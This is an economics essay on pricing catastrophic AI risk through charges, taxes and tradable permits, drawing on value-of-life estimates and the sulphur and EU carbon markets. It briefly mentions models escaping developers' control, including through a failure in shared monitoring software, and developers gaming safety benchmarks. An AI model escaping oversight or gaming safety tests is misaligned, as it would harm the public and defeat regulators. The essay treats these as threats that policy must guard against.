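Shulman and Thornley then propose a package of precautions costing less than $400 billion over ten years, and assume that it cuts the chance of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. Since a catastrophe would kill at least five of every nine people, the package would save about 181,500 American lives on average. At $7 million a life, the bottom of the government's range, that is worth $1.27 trillion. If the government pays everything now, gets the benefit only after ten years, and discounts at 7% a year, the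 highest rate in its guidance, the benefit is still $646 billion. About 80% of it goes to Americans already alive.

A cut of 0.1 points is 1,000 risk units, so this cautious calculation implies about $650 million a unit. With the values the two consider more reasonable, including a cut of 0.5 points, the benefit exceeds $8 trillion, or $1.6 billion a unit.

The weak point is the estimate that the package would cut risk by 0.1 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley support it by imagining many worlds like ours and judging that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them, which is a plausible guess. The package is also mostly about pandemics, which account for about $300 billion of the $320 billion in costs they itemise, while up to $10 billion goes on AI safety and governance. They argue that the pandemic measures would pay for themselves by preventing outbreaks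 like Covid. At $650 million a unit, the AI spending would also repay its own cost if it removed about 16 units in ten years.

### Why the price changes when the risk is large

Studies of the value of life usually concern risks of around 1 in 10,000, or 100 units. Multiplying their results up to a 10% risk would give a value of $1 million a person, which most people could not pay even over a lifetime. As people give up income, each remaining dollar matters more to them. Jones assumes that an extra dollar is worth four times as much to someone who consumes half as much. On that assumption, a country that had already given up 20% of its income would value the next unit of risk at 64% (0.8²) of the original price, or about $2.2 billion instead of $3.4 billion.

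But developers impose danger on people rather than sell them safety, so the right amount may be what people would need as compensation, which their wealth doesn't limit. For one unit of risk, this is almost the same as what they would pay for safety, about $10 a person, but for large risks the two amounts differ greatly. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, uses a formula for well-being in which extra consumption adds less and less. Under that formula, if a life is worth about 100 times yearly consumption, no increase in consumption would compensate a person for a risk of death much above 1%.

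Other dangers also complicate the calculation. In *Averting Catastrophes*, Martin and Pindyck (2015) consider two disasters that are certain to happen, each of which would halve future consumption. If people faced only one, they would give up 33% of consumption to prevent it. If they faced both, they would give up 40% to prevent one, because the other will make them poorer and each remaining dollar will matter more. They would give up 60% to prevent both, which is less than the 80% they would give up if the two amounts could simply be added.

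Now suppose that preventing each disaster costs 35%. Preventing either one is worthwhile by itself, because it is worth 40%. But once people have given up 40% for the first, giving up 60% in total would take a third of what remains. Preventing the second is therefore worth 33% and costs 35%, so the best policy is to prevent just one. A similar limit applies to many small disasters. In another of their examples, preventing each disaster is worth 2% of consumption and costs 1.5%, and society should stop after preventing 17, however many remain.

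Ten units from one developer are worth $100 to each American, which is too little for any of this to matter. A government pricing thousands of units would have to consider how much it already spends to guard against pandemics and nuclear war. Martin and Pindyck's disasters make people poorer but do not kill them. That difference matters because a second danger that could end humanity would lower the value of preventing the first, since people saved from one might die in the other.

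### Counting people who do not yet exist

All the figures so far leave out people who would never be born. If Jones's model included one future generation as large as the present one, and each newborn's life were valued at twice that of an average living American, the value at stake would triple. The charge would rise from $3.4 billion to about $10 billion.

The arithmetic doesn't justify counting only one generation. If humanity lasted another million years with 10 billion births a century, 100 trillion more people would be born. At $10 million per person, the charge for one risk unit would be $1,000 trillion, about eight times the world's yearly output.

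Discounting future lives reduces the total, but the total then depends on the discount rate. About 130 million people are born each year. If that continued for ever and each year's births counted for 2% less than the previous year's, future births would be worth 6.5 billion present lives, and the worldwide charge would rise from $83 billion to $148 billion. At a rate of 0.1%, they would be worth 130 billion present lives. A 2% rate is normal for money but much harder to justify for lives, because it makes a death a century from now count for about a seventh of one today.

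Many people also deny that it is a great loss if future people never exist. Shulman and Thornley argue that a democracy could not base its policy on the view that it is, because that would justify extreme sacrifices now for tiny cuts in risk. They suggest counting future people only as far as living citizens are willing to pay for them. If Americans would give an average of $5 a year, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on refuges from which survivors might rebuild civilisation. This approach keeps the charge finite and leaves the choice to voters, although future people, who have the most to lose, cannot vote. It is probably the only version of the charge that a legislature would adopt.

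### Whether the expected loss could be infinite

Weitzman raised a deeper difficulty, which he called the dismal theorem. An expected loss is the sum of all possible losses, each weighted by its probability, and it is finite only if the probabilities shrink faster than the losses grow.

In Weitzman's model, people don't know how widely future outcomes are spread and must estimate it from a limited number of observations. Even if the outcomes follow a normal curve, uncertainty about its width makes extreme outcomes more likely. Each step down a logarithmic scale of consumption multiplies the value of an extra unit by the same factor, while the probability of falling that far declines much more slowly. The product of this value and probability grows without limit, and so does the amount people should give up today for one more certain unit of consumption in the future.

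The theorem needs three conditions. First, nothing known in advance limits the size of the loss. Second, the spread of possible losses is uncertain, and neither the data nor earlier knowledge rules out a very large spread. Third, the value of extra consumption rises without limit as consumption approaches zero.

Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, shows how restrictive these conditions are. Suppose that the probability of a very low level of consumption *c* is proportional to *c*^*k*, and that an extra unit of consumption is then worth *c*^(−α). The expected value of that extra unit is finite only if α is less than *k* + 1. Nordhaus puts *k* at about 3, based on falls in output across 188 countries between 1950 and 2007 and on other data. The expected value would then be infinite only if α were at least 4, a stronger aversion to risk than economists normally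 observe. Jones uses an α of 2. But people survived in the countries that lost half their output, so those countries' history is poor evidence about extinction.

Nordhaus's objection to the third condition is more convincing. If zero consumption were infinitely bad, the world should pay $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid however small the chance of a collision, and nobody would accept that. Once extinction has a finite value, the expected loss is finite too. Nordhaus also points out that the theorem doesn't include policy choices. Even if the expected loss is infinite, there can still be a sensible best choice if no available policy affects the very worst outcomes. A charge depends only on the difference a developer's own action makes.

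Weitzman also made the sum finite by setting a minimum level of consumption, based on something like a value of life for civilisation as a whole. If that value is 100 times yearly consumption per person, the minimum is about 1% of present consumption, and if it is 1,000 times, the minimum is 0.1%. Weitzman argued that the answer then depends heavily on this value, which nobody knows. Anthoff and Tol (2021) tested the theorem on climate change. Two of their three models did not support it, the third did when discount rates were low, and they could not reject it in an analysis of many published estimates.

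Putting a value on each life makes the charge for extinction risk finite, unless the regulator counts future people without limit. The regulator still has to choose that value, and it can't do so just by collecting more data about past disasters.

### What AI's benefits take off the bill

AI may also save lives, and a developer will want credit for them. In slides from August 2025, Jones calculates that people who are not very averse to risk should accept a 33% chance of extinction in return for AI that raises economic growth to 10% a year. Somewhat more cautious people should accept 2% or less, because they gain little from more goods when they are already rich. If AI also halved death rates, even cautious people should accept 25%.

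Those figures compare all of AI's benefits with all of its risk. A charge should be reduced only by the benefits to people other than the developer, because the developer's revenue already rewards it for the rest. Suppose taking one more risk unit lets a company develop a drug worth $3 billion to patients, which it sells to them for $2 billion. Patients gain the remaining $1 billion, so the net charge falls from $3.4 billion to $2.4 billion.

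The gain must also depend on the extra risk, so the company should get no reduction if a narrower and safer model could have found the same drug. Paying for such benefits separately, as Pigou proposed for research, would be better because the developer would then still save the full $3.4 billion for each unit of risk it removed.

The table gives the charge under each valuation, before any such credit. The last column shows how many units a year would use up all the revenue of the developer with $50 billion. The first row is for a catastrophe that kills at least five-ninths of people, and the other rows are for extinction.

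| Whose lives count, and at what value | Charge per risk unit | Units that use up $50bn |
|---|---|---|
| Americans at $7m, discounted for ten years (Shulman and Thornley's cautious case) | $0.65bn | 77 |
| Americans at $10m | $3.4bn | 15 |
| Americans at $14.2m | $4.8bn | 10 |
| Americans at $10m, plus one future generation on Jones's terms | $10bn | 5 |
| Everyone alive, valued by income | $14bn | 4 |
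| Everyone alive at $10m | $83bn | 0.6 |
| Everyone alive at $10m, plus future births discounted at 2% a year | $148bn | 0.3 |
| 100 trillion future people at $10m, undiscounted | $1,000 trillion | 0.00005 |

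## Risk charges: who would pay, when, and with what effect

A law that turned a price per risk unit into a tax would have to specify which acts trigger the charge, who assesses it, what earns a discount and where the money goes. Such a law might treat Developer A as follows, at the earlier price of $20 million a unit.

### From training run to tax bill

A developer can create risk while training a model, while using it internally, and after releasing it to others. If a law charged only for release, it would not cover a model that escaped from the company's own computers before then. Charging only for training would require payment before anyone knew what the model could do. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan 2026), an economic model of competing AI companies, separates the danger of training a stronger model, which grows with each step up in capability, from the danger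 of having a model in use, which grows with each month. A law could likewise charge developers once for each training run and then regularly for as long as the model operates.

Suppose A's training run carries one unit of risk, internal use carries three units a year, and public release adds six more a year. A pays $20 million when it starts training, $60 million for each year of internal use, and another $120 million for each year the model is on sale. If A withdraws the model, the annual payments stop. But if A publishes the model's weights, the numbers anyone needs to run a copy, it can never withdraw them. It should then pay for later years in advance, a total of $1.2 billion if the extra risk lasts ten years.

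The developer is the natural taxpayer because it decides how to train the model and which safeguards to install. Other companies often train the model further, and Faivre and Cen warn that taxing every kind of training would discourage useful adaptation. A hospital that adapts a finished model to its own records should owe nothing, but a company that strips out the safeguards should pay for the risk it adds.

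Before each stage, A would file its evidence and an independent agency would set the number of units, applying the audited discounts described earlier. Some of the auditing may happen anyway. Six leading AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026, and Gan reports that it calls for outside checks of their safety controls. However, the accord is voluntary and does not require the companies to publish the results.

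If confirmed safeguards cut the risk from A's release from six units to two, A saves $80 million a year. The discount should depend on the risk removed rather than the money spent, because a company can easily relabel ordinary engineering as safety work. Faivre and Cen consider lower taxes for systems that do well on safety benchmarks, but these would encourage companies to game the tests, as described earlier. Subsidies are another option. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), which models a company selling other firms access to its AI, finds that fines and subsidies both increase safety investment. Fines reduce profits and might slow adoption, while subsidies need public money.

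Company A could appeal to a tribunal, but it should pay first and get its money back with interest if it wins. Otherwise, even with a weak case, delaying a $200 million bill by a year would be worth $10 million to the company at an interest rate of 5%.

Developers have an incentive to remove risk because they must pay for it, so the government could use the revenue in almost any way without weakening that incentive. It could divide the money equally among the public, who bear the risk. It could also fund oversight, which is short of money. According to Faivre and Cen, Congress's appropriations for 2026 included up to $10 million for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body. Developer B alone would pay $200 million a year. But if safeguards became cheap and B removed its ten units of risk, that revenue would disappear. An agency funded by the charge would also have a reason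 to overcount risk, so a fixed fee is a better way to fund it.

Returning the money to the industry would win more support from companies but weaken the incentive. If three equally large developers got the revenue back in proportion to market share, each would recover a third of every dollar it paid, and the effective charge would fall from $20 million to about $13 million.

In the United States, a tax has a political advantage because, as Faivre and Cen point out, Congress can pass major tax bills by a simple majority, while other laws often need a larger one. But Senate rules exclude provisions from these bills if their effect on the budget is merely incidental, so a bill might be able to include the charge but not the agency that assesses it.

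### Taxes on tokens, computing power and data

Most proposed AI taxes have aims other than pricing catastrophic risk. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) proposes a surcharge on the text and other output that people buy from AI models. It is meant to replace revenue that governments lose if AI displaces workers, and to give countries that use AI a share of the proceeds even if they host no developers. The tax would apply only to final consumers, so it would not cover training or a developer's internal use. At a rate of 10%, a $1 bill would carry 10 cents of tax, so an attacker who needed only a few answers about a pathogen would pay almost nothing.

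A compute tax charges for each calculation. *AI Cap-and-Trade* presents it as a penalty for inefficiency, and the tax could also slow development in general. A data tax could depend on how much human-made material a company trains on, and Faivre and Cen suggest exemptions for companies that pay the creators.

| Tax | Charged on | Main aim | An easy way to lower the bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk charge | Units of catastrophic risk | Less danger to others | Add safeguards, or persuade the assessor |
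| Token tax | Sales of model output | Public revenue as wages shrink | Give shorter answers |
| Compute tax | Calculations | Efficiency, or slower development | Train more efficiently |
| Data tax | Human-made training data | Payment for creators | Use machine-made data |
| Data-centre tax | Electricity or water | Local costs | Move the data centre |

### When dearer computing power makes a race more dangerous

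A compute tax might still reduce catastrophic risk as a side effect, because it is much easier to collect than a risk charge. Whether it would do so is the subject of Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*. In their model, companies compete for a prize, and each buys computing power and divides it between performance and safety. Better performance raises a company's chance of winning. More safety lowers the chance of a disaster, in which nobody gets the prize and everyone suffers a loss. Performance *p* and safety *s* follow

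*p* = *BX*ₚ^β

*s* = *AX*ₛ^α × *p*^(−θ).

*X*ₚ and *X*ₛ are the amounts of computing power spent on each, and *A* and *B* are constants. The exponents β and α measure how quickly performance and safety improve with computing power, and θ measures how much harder safety becomes as performance rises. Safety is expressed as odds, so *s* = 9 means nine chances to one, or a 10% risk that this company causes a disaster. Putting the first equation into the second gives

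*s* = (*A*/*B*^θ) × *X*ₛ^α × *X*ₚ^(−θβ).

When computing power becomes more expensive, companies buy less of it for both safety and performance. If both amounts halve, *s* is multiplied by (1/2)^(α − θβ), so it rises only if θ is greater than α/β. Jensen and colleagues find the same condition when they solve the model numerically for identical competitors. If safety and performance both grow with the square root of computing power, the threshold for θ is 1. Starting from a 10% risk, halving both amounts lowers the risk to about 7% if θ is 2 but raises it to about 12% if θ is 0.5.

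A compute tax therefore helps if capable models are much harder to make safe, and backfires if safety mainly needs a lot of computing power. Nobody knows θ for catastrophic risk. Exempting safety research would avoid the problem, because cutting only *X*ₚ raises *s* for any positive θ. But inspectors would have to separate safety research from capability research, and much work serves both.

In the model, a large enough subsidy to one company can make a disaster as unlikely as the government wishes, because that company can win easily and still invest in safety. Smaller subsidies can make a disaster more likely, and subsidising a company that is only somewhat more cautious than its rivals often does. A discount for safeguards should therefore be open to every developer on the same terms.

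### When developers are more optimistic than the public

A charge on risk itself gives developers no reason to cut back on safety, but it has to influence developers who think the risk is smaller than the regulator does. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (*Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, 2025) study this disagreement in a model with one developer, *N* identical households and two periods.

A household gets a value *v* from using the AI system, after allowing for any harm to itself, and the developer sets a price that captures all of it. Each additional user also harms every household and the developer by an unknown amount. The public expects this harm to be *h*ₛ for each of them, and the developer expects a lower figure, *h*_d. Release benefits society if

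*v* ≥ (*N* + 1)*h*ₛ,

but an untaxed developer counts only its own loss and releases whenever *v* ≥ *h*_d.

Suppose an AI system is worth $100 to each user. The public expects each user to cause $120 of harm to others, while the developer expects $60. If the government taxes the developer afterwards for actual damage, the developer expects to pay $60 per user and releases the system. The tax would have stopped the release if the developer had also expected $120. A charge of $120 per user in advance stops the release whatever the developer believes, which is a good reason not to rely on liability alone.

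Even this charge needs a correction, because an optimistic developer also underestimates its own loss. In the earlier example, that loss was $0.5 million per risk unit, so the right charge for a developer that believed the risk was zero would be slightly higher, at $20.5 million instead of $20 million.

Testing causes a larger error. In the first period, the developer can try the system on a limited number of people, and a larger sample makes it more likely that everyone learns how harmful the system is. In the second period, the developer releases or withdraws it. An optimistic developer thinks the test will probably go well, so it overvalues testing and exposes too many people. If the chance of learning rises with the square root of the sample, the sample the developer chooses rises with the square of the benefit it expects. A developer that sees a 50% chance of a good result, when the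 public sees 20%, would then test on up to 6.25 times as many people as it should.

In principle, a tax could correct for each developer's beliefs. But the government cannot observe those beliefs, and developers would pretend to be pessimistic to pay less. A single rate per user would be right only on average.

Guerreiro and colleagues therefore propose a two-stage approval process. If expected harm is low, the regulator allows full release at once. If it is high, the regulator caps the number of test users, then uses the results to decide whether to permit full release or order the developer to withdraw the system. In the model, this achieves the best possible outcome because the regulator needs to know only what the public expects.

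This result only partly weakens the case for taxes. A simple tax still produces the right release decision in the second period, since the government can set it at zero for a beneficial system and take all the revenue from a harmful one. The result also applies only to taxes with a constant rate per user. Guerreiro and colleagues acknowledge that a tax could match their scheme by confiscating the revenue of any developer that chose the wrong sample size, though such a tax would in effect be a permit.

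Their own scheme depends on the assumption that a system does no harm in the second period if the developer withdraws it, which is false for published weights and for a system that has escaped. A trial on a few thousand people would also provide little evidence about the risk of a one-in-a-million catastrophe. To assess that risk, the first stage would have to consist of expert attacks on a contained system.

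Sebastian Mallaby, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, favours a similar approach. His *Foreign Affairs* essay on the "AI trilemma" is about America's attempts to stay ahead of China, calm an anxious public and keep innovation alive. In a June 2026 Council interview about the essay, *The AI Trilemma + Open-Weight Proliferation + the "Singularity Delusion"*, he calls for a federal authority that would test frontier models before release, as the Food and Drug Administration tests medicines. Testing would be compulsory, and a model that gave advice on building a bioweapon could not be sold at any price.

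### What a charge does to a race

Developers often argue that if they hold back, a rival will build the same dangerous system anyway. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) shows why fear of catastrophe does not stop such a race. Suppose the first company to deploy wins $100 billion, and the expected loss from a catastrophe is $600 billion for each company, whoever deploys. A company that deploys first expects to lose $500 billion overall, while one that lets its rival deploy expects to lose $600 billion. Deploying first leaves the company $100 billion better off, however large the catastrophe.

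A charge that only the deploying company pays does not cancel out in this way. In the example, any such charge above $100 billion makes waiting the better choice. Tan reaches a similar conclusion about liability. With two competitors, a private cost equal to their combined loss removes the incentive to deploy a system expected to do more harm than good. Sharing the prize can also remove this incentive.

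Gan considers three competing companies that each put half their computing power into capability research, with an assumed 75% chance of catastrophe over the next 18 months. Gan estimates that if each company counted the losses its speed imposes on the other two, it would cut capability research to 3.1% of its computing power, and the risk would fall to 33%. A common rule on research would reduce the risk to 6%. The risk is higher without the rule because each company still wants to arrive first. If the starting risk is instead assumed to be 25%, it would fall to about 8% without the common rule and 4% with it.

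These results understate what a full risk charge could do, because Gan counts only losses to the companies. In the model, a racing company accepts another month's delay only if this lowers the hazard (roughly the probability, when it is small) by at least 8.3 percentage points, while under the common rule, 0.25 points is enough. If the harm to others is 40 times the developer's own loss, as it was earlier, a charge for that harm would make the company count 41 times as much loss. It would then accept a month's delay for about 0.2 points, which is slightly more cautious than the common rule.

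A risk charge could be so large that it is almost a ban. With a 6% risk remaining, each of the three companies would be responsible for about 20,000 units and would owe $400 billion, which is most of the value of a company worth $500 billion. Charging only for units above a free allowance would lower the bill and preserve the incentive to reduce risk, as free permits do.

Cutting the prize for winning by two-thirds also lowers the risk in Gan's model, from 75% to 49%. Faivre and Cen suggest taxing the exceptional profits of companies that build very large models, but note that such a tax does not price particular harms. It could still be useful alongside a risk charge because it makes winning less valuable.

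A discount for safeguards would work best if the company also paid for the risk that its speed creates. When Gan's model raises every company's safety research from 5% to 25% of its computing power, the companies respond by racing faster, and the risk falls only from 75% to 54%. In a companion paper on a single developer, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) finds that the risk falls from 75% to 51% when the developer moves computing power from customers to safety research without delaying its new capabilities.

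### The first developer to reach a capability

A flat charge doesn't account for the order in which companies develop a dangerous capability. Suppose the first model that can guide someone through making a dangerous virus adds 100 risk units, and an equally capable second model adds only ten, because attackers can already use the first. If the agency charges each developer for the average of 55 units, each pays $1.1 billion. The first developer should have paid $2 billion and the second $200 million, so the charge does too little to delay the first model, which adds the most risk.

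Fudenberg and Koh (2026) use a model in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* in which the leader matters even more. The danger depends on how far ahead the most advanced company is of a safety threshold, such as the state of alignment research. A company behind the leader adds no danger until it overtakes the leader. In the pattern of behaviour they study, the follower always races, while the leader stops at a chosen distance and waits for safety research or its rival to catch up.

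The agency could charge each developer for the danger its model adds to that from models already available. Whoever releases first would pay more than those who follow, which is useful when being first brings an advantage. But a follower should get the lower rate only for misuse that existing models already make possible. Any risk that its own system escapes human control is additional, and a follower with weak safeguards may create more of that risk than the leader.

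Once rivals have caught up with the first developer, withdrawing its model would remove little risk. If its charge fell to reflect this, the developer would gain by helping rivals catch up. Fixing the charge for a set period would avoid that incentive.

### Rich companies and systems beyond control

A developer with $50 billion a year in revenue could spend all of it on 2,500 units at $20 million each, which add up to a 0.25% chance of catastrophe every year. As with Developer B, that is acceptable if the price is right, but if the price is too low, the company's wealth makes the mistake more dangerous. The agency could charge a higher rate for each additional unit, but companies might then split up to stay in the lower bands. A firm ceiling on risk, alongside the charge, would be harder to avoid.

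Once a system is out of control, its developer can no longer reduce the risk by switching it off, so a larger charge would have no effect. Charges therefore have to begin with training and internal use, while the developer can still choose a safer course, and the agency needs a separate power to order a shutdown.

### Developers abroad

If only one country charges for risk, its developers may move abroad or lose ground to foreign rivals. In Gan's model, when only one of the three companies slows to the pace of the common rule, the other two reduce their research only from 50% to 35% of computing power. The risk falls from 75% to 57%, and this drop is 27% of the reduction the rule would achieve if it bound all three.

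A company that moved its computers abroad might still have to pay the charge. Irwin and colleagues want governments to collect token taxes where people use a model rather than where its owner hosts it, and a risk charge could likewise apply to every developer that sells in the country. Training runs are also hard to hide because, as Mallaby notes in the Council on Foreign Relations interview, they need huge, visible clusters of chips.

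A border adjustment applies a domestic charge to imports. The European Union does this for carbon. Importers of steel, cement and some other goods pay for the emissions from producing them, less any carbon price already paid abroad. For AI, a foreign developer would pay the domestic rate minus any risk charge it had paid at home. Domestic developers should get no refund on exports, because a catastrophe caused by an exported model could kill people anywhere.

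A foreign developer should pay for all the risk its model creates, since the danger does not depend on where its customers live. But it can avoid the charge by leaving the market, so a border adjustment becomes less able to enforce the charge as it rises. Suppose the developer has ten units of risk and earns $1 billion a year in the country. At $20 million a unit, it would pay $200 million to stay. At $3.4 billion a unit, the price given earlier for extinction risk when only American lives count, it would owe $34 billion, so it would leave and continue to impose the same risk from abroad.

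A tax on sales would not apply to models that anyone can download for free. In June 2026, Mallaby estimated that Chinese developers were about eight months behind the American frontier, and expected them to publish the weights of a model as capable at hacking as Anthropic's Mythos.

Countries could also coordinate their rates. If each one charged for the expected harm to its own residents, the charges would add up to the world price without any government having to value foreign lives. Each developer would owe money to every country it endangered. But a leading developer's home country gains from undercharging it, and other countries can collect their share only if the developer has sales or assets within their reach.

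## A market in permits for catastrophe probability

Unlike a risk charge, a permit market caps the total amount of risk. The best-known working model is the American market in allowances for sulphur dioxide, the gas from coal-fired power plants that causes acid rain. The government gave plants allowances to emit a stated number of tons, and a plant that emitted less could sell or save the allowances it didn't use (Schmalensee and Stavins, 2012, *The SO2 Allowance Trading System*). Permits for catastrophic risk would need different rules, because no instrument measures the risk and nobody can collect what is owed after the worst outcome.

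### What a permit would allow

One permit could cover one risk unit for one calendar year. The regulator would need to define the catastrophe carefully, because companies would trade permits one for one. If a $200 billion cyberattack and human extinction both counted, a developer could buy a permit from a company that had made cyberattacks less likely and use it to run a greater risk of extinction. The expected loss from one risk unit is $200,000 for the cyberattack and, even counting only American lives, $3.4 billion for extinction. The regulator would need a separate cap for each kind of harm, or an exchange rate between them.

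Congress set the sulphur cap at 8.95 million tons a year, half the 1980 level, without basing it on a comparison of costs and benefits. It chose that level partly because deeper cuts looked much more expensive and partly to satisfy environmentalists and a presidential campaign pledge. Later estimates put the benefits at $59 billion to $116 billion a year and the costs at no more than $2 billion. More than 95% of the benefits came from better human health, which was not why Congress had acted. These figures suggest that a tighter cap would have been worth its cost, but the law gave the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) no power to change it. A law on AI permits should include that power from the start. It should also account for how risk adds up over time, since 100 units a year for a century amount to about a 1% chance of catastrophe.

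Power companies could save sulphur allowances for later years, and many cut their emissions early to do so. Saving has some merit for AI too, because a developer that postpones a dangerous project gives safety research time to catch up. But if the annual cap were 100 units of risk and developers saved all their permits for five years, they could impose 600 units in the sixth, so the regulator should limit savings. It should forbid borrowing permits from future years, because borrowing brings risk forward to a time when safeguards are less developed, and a developer that goes bankrupt will never return the permits it borrowed.

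Under most pollution schemes, companies surrender their permits after the year ends, once they know how much they emitted. An AI developer would have to surrender its permits before each training run, period of internal use or release.

The penalty for emitting sulphur without an allowance was $2,000 a ton, about seven times the price at the 2004 auction. With continuous monitoring, compliance was nearly 100%. If a permit for catastrophe probability sold for $20 million, a fine at the same multiple would be about $150 million per missing unit. But if the regulator caught only one violation in ten, the average fine per violation would be $15 million, less than the price of a permit. Fines for hidden risk would have to be much larger, and the regulator would also need the power to stop the activity.

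A developer that publishes a model's weights should surrender permits for later years in advance, just as it would pay a charge in advance. If publication adds six units a year for ten years, the developer needs six permits for each of those years. The regulator would therefore have to sell permits for future years. EPA's *SO2 Allowance Auctions* describes a precedent, the sale of allowances that become usable seven years later. Each publication would also leave fewer permits for everyone else. If developers published one such model every year, these models would take up 60 of the 100 units by the tenth year.

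### Who gets the permits first

In theory, if certain conditions hold, trading moves permits to the same final users at the same total cost, whoever received them first. Hahn and Stavins call this the independence property in *The Effect of Allowance Allocations on Cap-and-Trade System Performance*. Congress could therefore hand out free sulphur allowances in whatever way won the most votes.

Free permits would cause more trouble for AI. *AI Cap-and-Trade* describes the two usual ways of dividing them. Under grandfathering, each company gets permits in proportion to its past emissions. The most dangerous developer would get the most permits, and every developer would have a reason to add risk before the scheme began. Under benchmarking, each company gets permits equal to its output times a standard rate. If the rate were one permit per $1 billion of revenue, a developer that grew from $25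 billion to $50 billion would get 25 more permits, and the regulator would have to cut the rate for everyone to stay within the cap. An auction avoids both problems. With 100 permits at $20 million each, it would raise $2 billion a year.

### When risks add up and when they don't

Trading permits one for one makes sense only if the total risk is the sum of the companies' risks. This is almost exactly true when the risks are small and independent.

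Adding risks together gives the wrong total when the probabilities are large. *Risk Contracts*, a forum post from around 2016, proposed a market in the risk of destroying the world, and one critic gave the example of playing Russian roulette seven times. Adding the risks gives seven-sixths, which is impossible, while the actual chance of dying is 72%. The author replied that the error is negligible for small probabilities, which is correct if the risks are independent.

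A shared cause of failure is a bigger problem for the permit market. Suppose all four developers use the same monitoring software, which has a 25-in-a-million chance of a failure that lets all four models escape together. Any one escape would cause the catastrophe. The regulator records 25 units for each developer, or 100 in total, but the true total is 25 because there is only one event. Now developer A replaces its software and sells its 25 permits to B, which uses them for a new and unrelated danger. A's change doesn't reduce the risk, because the software can still cause the catastrophe through the other three models. B's new danger therefore doubles the true total to 50, while the recorded total stays at 100.

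The regulator could avoid this by counting the shared cause once and letting a company sell permits only for the amount by which its own action reduces the total. Company A would then have nothing to sell until the other three had also replaced the software. Ordering all four to replace it would work better than trade.

The sulphur market had a milder form of the problem, because a ton of sulphur does more harm in some places than in others. Schmalensee and Stavins cite research suggesting that exchange rates based on damage would have worked better than trading all tons one for one.

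### Selling a reduction that did not happen

Suppose the cap is 100 units of risk, and each of four developers has 25 permits and imposes 25 units, independently of the others. Developer A installs new safeguards and reports that they have removed 20 units, when they have removed only two. It sells 20 permits to developer D for $400 million, and D expands until it imposes 45 units.

| Developer | Permits after the sale | Recorded risk | True risk |
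|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 5 | 23 |
| B | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| C | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| D | 45 | 45 | 45 |
| Total | 100 | 100 | 118 |

Every company has enough permits to cover its recorded risk, so an inspector who checked only the records would find nothing wrong. But at $20 million a unit, the 18 extra units amount to $360 million a year in expected harm. Company A may have reported its risk honestly, since its safeguards may have done well in tests and then failed against real attackers.

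If A had not been able to sell, its mistake would have done no harm, and the true total would have fallen to 98. The sale let D add 20 units of real risk in exchange for a reduction that was mostly imaginary. The regulator should not let A sell permits until an independent auditor has confirmed the reduction. If the auditor can confirm only two units, A may sell two permits and the total stays at 100. If better evidence later supports a larger reduction, A can sell more.

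Making A buy back 18 permits once the error was found would be a poor substitute, because the public would already have borne the extra risk and a market with four companies might not have 18 permits for sale. The auditor also has to check D, because D's expansion might add 60 units instead of 20.

### What happened in the sulphur and carbon markets

Sulphur regulators did not face this problem, because monitors measured what each plant emitted. Power-plant emissions fell from 15.9 million tons in 1990 to 10.2 million in 2004, although the plants generated 25% more electricity from coal. By 2010 emissions had fallen to 5.1 million tons. Schmalensee and Stavins report that trading cost between 15% and 90% less than various conventional rules would have. Trading did not cause all the cuts, since about a third of the early reductions came from railway deregulation, which made low-sulphur coal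 from Wyoming and Montana cheaper to deliver.

The market later collapsed because of decisions made outside it. The price passed $1,200 a ton in 2005, after the government had announced a rule that would tighten the cap. In July 2008 a federal court struck down the rule, partly because it did not account for where the emissions landed, and the price fell from $315 to $115 in a day. Later rules limited emissions state by state, so power companies had little reason to buy national allowances. EPA's *2024 SO2 Allowance Auction* (2024) records that one bidder bought all 125,000 allowances for immediate use at two cents each. EPA's *2026 SO2 Allowance Auction* (2026) shows that nobody bid in March 2026. Reilly's *Air pollution spikes as Trump doubles down on coal power* (2026) reports that coal plants' sulphur emissions had just risen by 18% in a year, to 705,000 tons. The cap did not restrain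 these emissions because they were less than a tenth of the 8.95 million tons it allowed.

The European Union's carbon market opened in 2005 with too high a cap. Governments had issued permits before they had reliable figures for companies' emissions. The first verified figures, in 2006, showed that companies had received about 4% more permits than they needed. The price fell from around €30 a tonne to almost nothing by the end of 2007, when that first batch of permits was about to expire. After the financial crisis, a new surplus grew to about two billion permits. Companies could save these, so the surplus kept prices low for years.

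Regulators eventually tightened the cap, and the emissions it covers have fallen by roughly 47%, according to *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (Christoph, 2026). Weak economic growth and subsidies for renewable power also contributed to the fall. Permit auctions raised €43.2 billion in 2025, according to *EU industrial emissions decreased by 3.3%* (Silva, 2026).

Industry still presses for looser rules. In November 2026, EU governments and the European Parliament provisionally agreed to give energy-intensive industries about 121 million free permits, according to The Brussels Times (*EU strikes carbon deal giving energy-intensive sectors millions in free allowances*, 2026). A few days later, Euronews reported that the weakened reform had put the EU's 2040 climate target at risk (*EU climate ambitions under threat as carbon market reform is softened*, 2026).

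An AI regulator could easily repeat Europe's first mistake. The forecasts of mass death described earlier come to about 1,600 risk units a year for the AI specialists and 280 for the superforecasters. Suppose the regulator believed the specialists and set a cap of 800 units to halve the risk. If the superforecasters were right, developers would have far more permits than they needed, so the permit price would fall to zero and nobody would reduce their risk.

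### Permits for computing power

Christoph proposes to avoid the measurement problem by issuing permits for computing power, which cloud companies already meter and bill. A regulator would decide which training runs are high-stakes and cap the total computing power available for them in a given period. Independent evaluators would give each developer a risk multiplier, with lower multipliers for better safeguards. For a run that uses 3 × 10²⁶ calculations, a developer with a multiplier of 0.5 would need permits for 1.5 × 10²⁶, and one with a multiplier of 2 would need permits for 6 × 10²⁶. Random audits and rising penalties would enforce the scheme, and revenue from auctioning permits could pay for auditors in countries that have none.

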